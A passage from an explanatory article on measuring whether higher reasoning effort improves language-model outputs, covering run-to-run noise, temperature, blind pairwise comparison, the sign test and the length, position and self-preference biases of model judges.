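|---|---:|---:|
| Off | 12.65% | |
| 1,920 tokens | 18.86% | +6.21 |
| 6,048 tokens | 25.04% | +6.18 |
| 30,000 tokens | 26.33% | +1.29 |
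| No separate cap | 27.17% | +0.84 |

The increases up to 6,048 tokens are three times the noise floor of 1.93 points. The last two increases are each below it, but together they add 2.13 points, just above it. Because these scores are averages of three runs, a fairer threshold would be $1.93/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.1$ points. By that threshold, the step to 30,000 tokens would count as a small gain, but the final step would still be indistinguishable from noise.

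The floor seems to depend heavily on the model. For single combinations of model and prompt, it ranged from 0.11 points for GPT-6 Astra to 3.50 for Kimi K3, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge Kimi K3 from one run. But as they point out, three repeats are very few for estimating a standard deviation. Kimi K3 averaged 17.13% on the prompt with the 3.50-point floor. Even if it had exactly that chance on every image, its scores would have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{0.171 \times 0.829/1{,}586} \approx 0.95$ points, but the measured standard deviation was 1.26. Luck in the three repeats probably exaggerated Kimi K3's noise and made GPT-6 Astra look almost perfectly steady, so the pooled figure is safer to use.

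The 1.93-point floor doesn't apply to other benchmarks, because it depends on the number of tasks. With 150 tasks that varied as much from run to run, the floor would be $1.93 \times \sqrt{1{,}586/150} \approx 6.3$ points. The 1.93 also covers only random variation between runs on the same images. A claim about counting in general would need a wider margin to allow for the choice of images.

### Why temperature zero is not a solution

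An alternative to measuring sampling noise is to try to remove it by setting the temperature to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same response.

Commercial services often give varying results even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes. The main reason, which Willison (2025) quotes from the same article, is that the load on the server changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the last digits of a result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ.

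Longer responses are more likely to differ between runs at temperature zero. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a near-tie that flips between runs. Two runs would then produce the same response with a probability of about 82% if it is 2,000 tokens long, but only about 0.2% if it is 60,000 tokens long. Setting the temperature to zero would therefore reduce the need for repeats least at high effort levels, where repeats are most expensive.

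Some reasoning models don't allow the setting at all, including o4-mini in Zhou and colleagues' study and GPT-5.5 at its default effort level.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even where it is possible, because this can turn luck into differences between questions. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, the variance of one answer is $1/4$, of which $1/12$ comes from differences between questions and $1/6$ from luck. Repeats can average away the $1/6$. At temperature zero, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong on the others. All of the $1/4$ then comes from differences between questions, so repeats cannot reduce it.

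The same rounding can distort a comparison of levels. If the chance of a right answer rises from 0.45 at low effort to 0.55 at high effort, the true effect is 10 points. At temperature zero, the model would always fail at low and always succeed at high, so every repeated run would show an effect of 100 points. The effect of temperature is less predictable with long reasoning, but repeated runs could still give consistent results that poorly reflect what users get at the normal setting.

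Lowering the temperature, but not to zero, seems to change average scores very little. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next between 0.3 and 1.0, its accuracy changed by less than a point. At 1.5, accuracy fell from 27.2% to 11.9%, mainly because many responses never finished. A tester whose users will run the model at its default temperature has little reason to use any other.

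## Judging outputs that have no single right answer

Drawings, essays and code reviews can't be checked with tests the way a script can, so someone has to judge which output is better, and that judge can be wrong. The judge's errors add to the sampling noise between runs. Random errors make a real difference between effort levels harder to see. A judge who favours one level can create an apparent difference where none exists, and generating more outputs won't correct that bias.

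Even with code, tests leave much of a solution's quality to judgement. *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* (bisonbear, 2026), on the evaluation site Stet, reports a run of GPT-5.5 at high effort on 21 tasks from the open-source project GraphQL-go-tools. The model resolved 19 tasks, but only 8 of its solutions passed code review.

### Hiding the level from the judge

A judge who knows that one pelican cost $3.30 and another 13 cents may look for signs that the more expensive one is better. Psychologists call the tendency to value work by the effort behind it the effort heuristic. In an experiment published in 2004, people tended to prefer whichever of two paintings they believed had taken longer. The evidence is mixed. FORRT's *The effort heuristic* lists a 2023 replication of two experiments from that study, which supported this result but did not clearly support the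 other.

A longer wait can make a model's answers seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use the same model with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Higher effort usually means a longer wait, so a judge who watches the runs live may rate high-effort answers more favorably because they took longer.

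How an answer appears on screen may affect judgments more than the wait does. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. The site sometimes, at random, showed a stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one word by word. Across 265 texts, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared word by word and 29% when it appeared all at once. Among answers that appeared word by word, slower ones had no detectable advantage, so the result from Tan and colleagues may not carry over to direct comparisons. It is safest to save every output first and then show them all in the same way.

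The choice of outputs can bias the result even if the judge doesn't know where they came from. Suppose high and low effort produce equally good drawings, but the tester shows the judge the best of three from high effort and the only one from low effort. Each of the four drawings is equally likely to be the best, so high effort wins with probability 3/4, and it would win at least nine of ten such comparisons about 24% of the time. Picking the best of three is reasonable if users will do the same, but then both levels should get three attempts, and each level's cost should include all three.

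### A blind comparison in pairs

A tester can avoid these problems by working in this order:

1. Write down the criteria, and which one matters most, before generating anything.
2. Generate the same number of outputs at each level, and keep all of them, including failures.
3. Remove the level, cost, time, token count and reasoning, and put every output in the same format.
4. Pair each output at one level with an output at the other level from the same prompt, and shuffle both the pairs and the sides.
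5. Have the judge record "left", "right" or "tie" for each pair.
6. Reveal the levels only when every verdict is final.

In Python, with the functions for saving left to the tester, the shuffling looks like this:

```
import random

pairs = list(zip(low_outputs, high_outputs))
random.shuffle(pairs)

for i, (low, high) in enumerate(pairs):
    sides = [("low", low), ("high", high)]
    random.shuffle(sides)
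    save_for_judge(i, left=sides[0][1], right=sides[1][1])
    save_key(i, left=sides[0][0], right=sides[1][0])
```

Writing the criteria first stops the judge from choosing them to suit a favourite. If one essay is livelier and the other more accurate, a judge without fixed criteria can justify either choice.

Removing the labels doesn't always hide the effort level, because the model may write noticeably longer answers at one level. To check, the tester can ask the judge to guess the level of each output. If about half the guesses are right, that suggests the blinding worked. A higher rate is harder to interpret, because a judge who assumes that the better output came from high effort will often be right if high effort is better.

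### The sign test

The sign test leaves out the ties and applies the McNemar test's coin-toss calculation to the remaining verdicts, assuming that the judge is fair. Ten tosses have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible outcomes. Of these, 45 have exactly eight heads, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the p-values are

$$\text{8 wins in 10: } \frac{2(45+10+1)}{1{,}024} \approx 0.11, \qquad \text{9 wins in 10: } \frac{2(10+1)}{1{,}024} \approx 0.02.$$

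Eight wins in ten may look decisive, but equally good levels would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

Ten pairs are also too few to detect most real differences. If the high-effort output is better in 70% of pairs and the judge always recognises it, high effort will win nine or more of ten pairs only 15% of the time. About 47 decided pairs are needed for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If the judge picks the better output only 80% of the time, high effort wins $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of pairs, and the number needed rises to about 134.

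The pairs also have to be independent, so each output should appear in only one pair. With three outputs at each level, a tester could compare every low output with every high one and get nine verdicts. If high won all nine, the sign test would give a p-value of $2/2^9 \approx 0.004$. But the nine verdicts come from only six outputs. If effort made no difference, each of the 20 possible sets of three outputs would be equally likely to take the top three places, so the correct p-value is $2/20 = 0.10$.

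Ten independent pairs of outputs from one prompt support a claim only about that prompt. At high effort, the model might draw a better pelican nine times out of ten but draw worse maps. A claim about drawings in general needs pairs from many prompts, and one pair from each is enough for the sign test.

The number of ties belongs in the report, even though a sign test ignores it. Nine wins, one loss and no ties give the same p-value as nine wins, one loss and 90 ties. In the second case, the judge usually couldn't tell the outputs apart, and few buyers would pay much more for high effort.

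### Language models as judges

Comparing 134 pairs of essays by hand takes days, so many testers use a language model instead. Model judges are fast and cheap, but they have their own biases.

#### Longer and better-formatted answers

When higher effort makes the answer longer, a judge that favours length will tend to favour high effort. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles and four models judge the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

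Some of that preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can include more of the article. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, provides more direct evidence of bias. When people rated two responses as tied but the model judge picked one, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

The preference for longer answers varies a great deal between judges and set-ups. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with one set of instructions and found almost no correlation between length and verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length. A fair judge should have called these pairs ties, but Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one 12 points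 more often. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge has a length preference, or which length it prefers.

Formatting had a larger effect in the same study. On 30 pairs with the same content, four of the five judges chose the version with markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists) 73–97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time on average. If outputs at one effort level have more headings and the reader doesn't care about them, the tester should convert all outputs to plain text before judging.

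The most relevant evidence on effort levels comes from *MA-Bench* (2026), in which models write planning briefs under a length cap. Raising effort from low to high changed scores by at most 0.08 across five models, with no consistent direction, although reasoning tokens rose at least tenfold. Removing the length cap raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078, about as much as the largest effect of effort, and GPT-5.4's by 0.123. Someone comparing effort levels without a cap could therefore easily mistake a gain from longer outputs for a gain from reasoning.

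#### The position of an answer

Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was 8.3 for GPT-5.4. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured the first answer on every criterion. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, whether that summary came first or second.

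Swapping the order of the two summaries changed the judges' choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and layout. A judge choosing at random would change its choice in 50% of pairs. Asking a judge again with the summaries in the same order doesn't reveal this sensitivity to order. Norman and colleagues found two judges that nearly always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured one position.

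#### A judge's own style

Model judges may also prefer their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answer. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own 2.94 places higher. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't certain that the other judges were right.

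When a program can check the criteria, its results show whether a judge model graded correctly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed output when it was their own. The bias was worse when judges compared two outputs than when they checked one output against a list of criteria.

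By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the influence of writing style by having models choose story elements from a fixed list. Self-preference disappeared after controlling for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. Both results make sense if judges respond mainly to a familiar style.

This bias matters less when comparing effort levels than when comparing models, because the same model wrote both outputs. It may still favor one level if that level's style is closer to the judge's own. Using a judge from another model family reduces that risk. Chae and colleagues also found that a selection scored higher when it was labeled "your own" than when it was attributed to another model, regardless of its actual source. Labels such as "high effort" might have a similar effect, so the tester should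 hide them from model judges too.

### Correcting for a model judge's biases

The remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. In Soumik's version, an output wins only if it wins both times, and any disagreement counts as a tie. A judge that always chose the first answer would then produce only ties. Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "Equal" and had them assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%.

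The two verdicts on a pair still count as one comparison. If high effort wins eight pairs and loses two, counting each pair twice changes the result to 16 wins in 20 and lowers the p-value from 0.11 to 0.01 without adding any evidence.

Length is harder to correct for. The tester can set the same word limit at every level, if users will have that limit too, or count only pairs in which the two answers are similar in length. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the second method when it compared medical models with the general models they came from. One model's win rate fell from 75.3% to 59.5% under this restriction, while another's fell only from 73.1% to 69.8%.

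With more pairs, the tester can estimate the preference at equal length. If $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers high, a simple model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log_2\frac{\text{length at high}}{\text{length at low}}.$$

When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so $a$ alone gives the preference. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) used a similar method to test whether a judge preferred the paper's new explanations to alternatives. Each doubling of the length ratio added 1.19 to the log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. At equal length, the judge preferred the new explanations 61% of the time, compared with 57% before the correction, so differences in length had reduced their measured advantage.

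Correcting for length requires some pairs in which the high-effort output isn't longer. If high effort always produces twice as much text, the tester can't separate the effect of length from the effect of effort. The correction can also remove a real benefit, as when a code review is longer because it reports more bugs. The tester should report both the corrected and uncorrected results, and use the judging criteria to decide whether the extra length helps the reader.

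#### Checking a sample against people

None of these corrections shows that the judge values what readers value. For that, people have to judge a sample of the same pairs blind. Raw agreement flatters the judge, because some agreement arises by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. On one group of 51 items in *MA-Bench*, the model judge agreed with experts 75% of the time. The experts failed 53% of the items and the judge failed 47%, so chance alone would give agreement of $0.53 \times 0.47 + 0.47 \times 0.53 \approx 0.50$. Kappa is then about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

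The sample should also show whether the judge's errors depend on length, which can happen even when the judge agrees well with people overall. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about code, model judges scored short answers 4.85 points lower than people did, but answers of 100 to 300 words only 1.16 points lower. If low effort gave short answers and high effort gave medium ones, judges like these would shift the score difference about 3.7 points in favour of high effort, compared with human scoring.

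### Two practitioners' tests

The company behind 16x Eval, an application for testing models, retested GPT-5 at high effort after users suggested that the default medium effort had limited its performance. In *GPT-5 High Reasoning Evaluation*, Liang (2025) reports that the average human rating on seven coding tasks rose from 7.71 out of 10 at medium effort to 8.86 at high effort. The post also promotes the application.

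The design has some good features. Both levels faced the same tasks, a person rated the results against written criteria, and the company streamed the evaluation live. Liang also reports tasks on which high effort did no better, including one where the rating fell from 8.75 to 8.5.

But nearly all of the gain came from one task. The ratings rose by $7 \times (8.86 - 7.71) \approx 8$ points in total, and 7.5 of those points came from a TypeScript problem whose rating rose from 1 to 8.5. Ratings for the other six tasks rose by about 0.1 points on average. At medium effort, the model had failed to produce a working solution to the TypeScript problem, so judge bias is unlikely to explain the jump. Running that task several more times at medium effort would show whether the model usually fails it.

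Blinding matters more when the difference is small. On a chart-drawing task, the rating rose from 8.5 to 9.25, partly because of an interactive feature that Liang found creative. Liang doesn't mention hiding the effort level, and an evaluator who had just heard that high effort was GPT-5's true strength might have been more inclined to admire the feature.

On tasks where results varied widely, each effort level got two attempts, and only the higher rating counted. This rule applies equally to both levels but favours the less predictable one. Suppose one level always scores 8 and the other scores 7 or 9 with equal probability. Both average 8 on a single attempt, but if only the better of two attempts counts, the second level averages 8.5.

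Stet compared GPT-5.5 at four effort levels on 26 tasks from GraphQL-go-tools. bisonbear compares two runs at high effort, which help show how large a gap between levels must be to exceed the variation between runs at the same level. In the second run, resolved tasks fell from 19 to 18 out of 21, solutions rated equivalent from 14 to 12, and solutions that passed code review from 8 to 7, but the average code-review score improved.

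bisonbear was checking whether the model had got worse and calls the falls "a real directional regression". The counts did fall, but a net loss of two tasks can't give a McNemar p-value below 0.5, however many tasks changed. A gap of one or two tasks between effort levels would be equally weak evidence. The measures also moved in different directions, so a tester who chose among them afterwards could report either an improvement or a decline.
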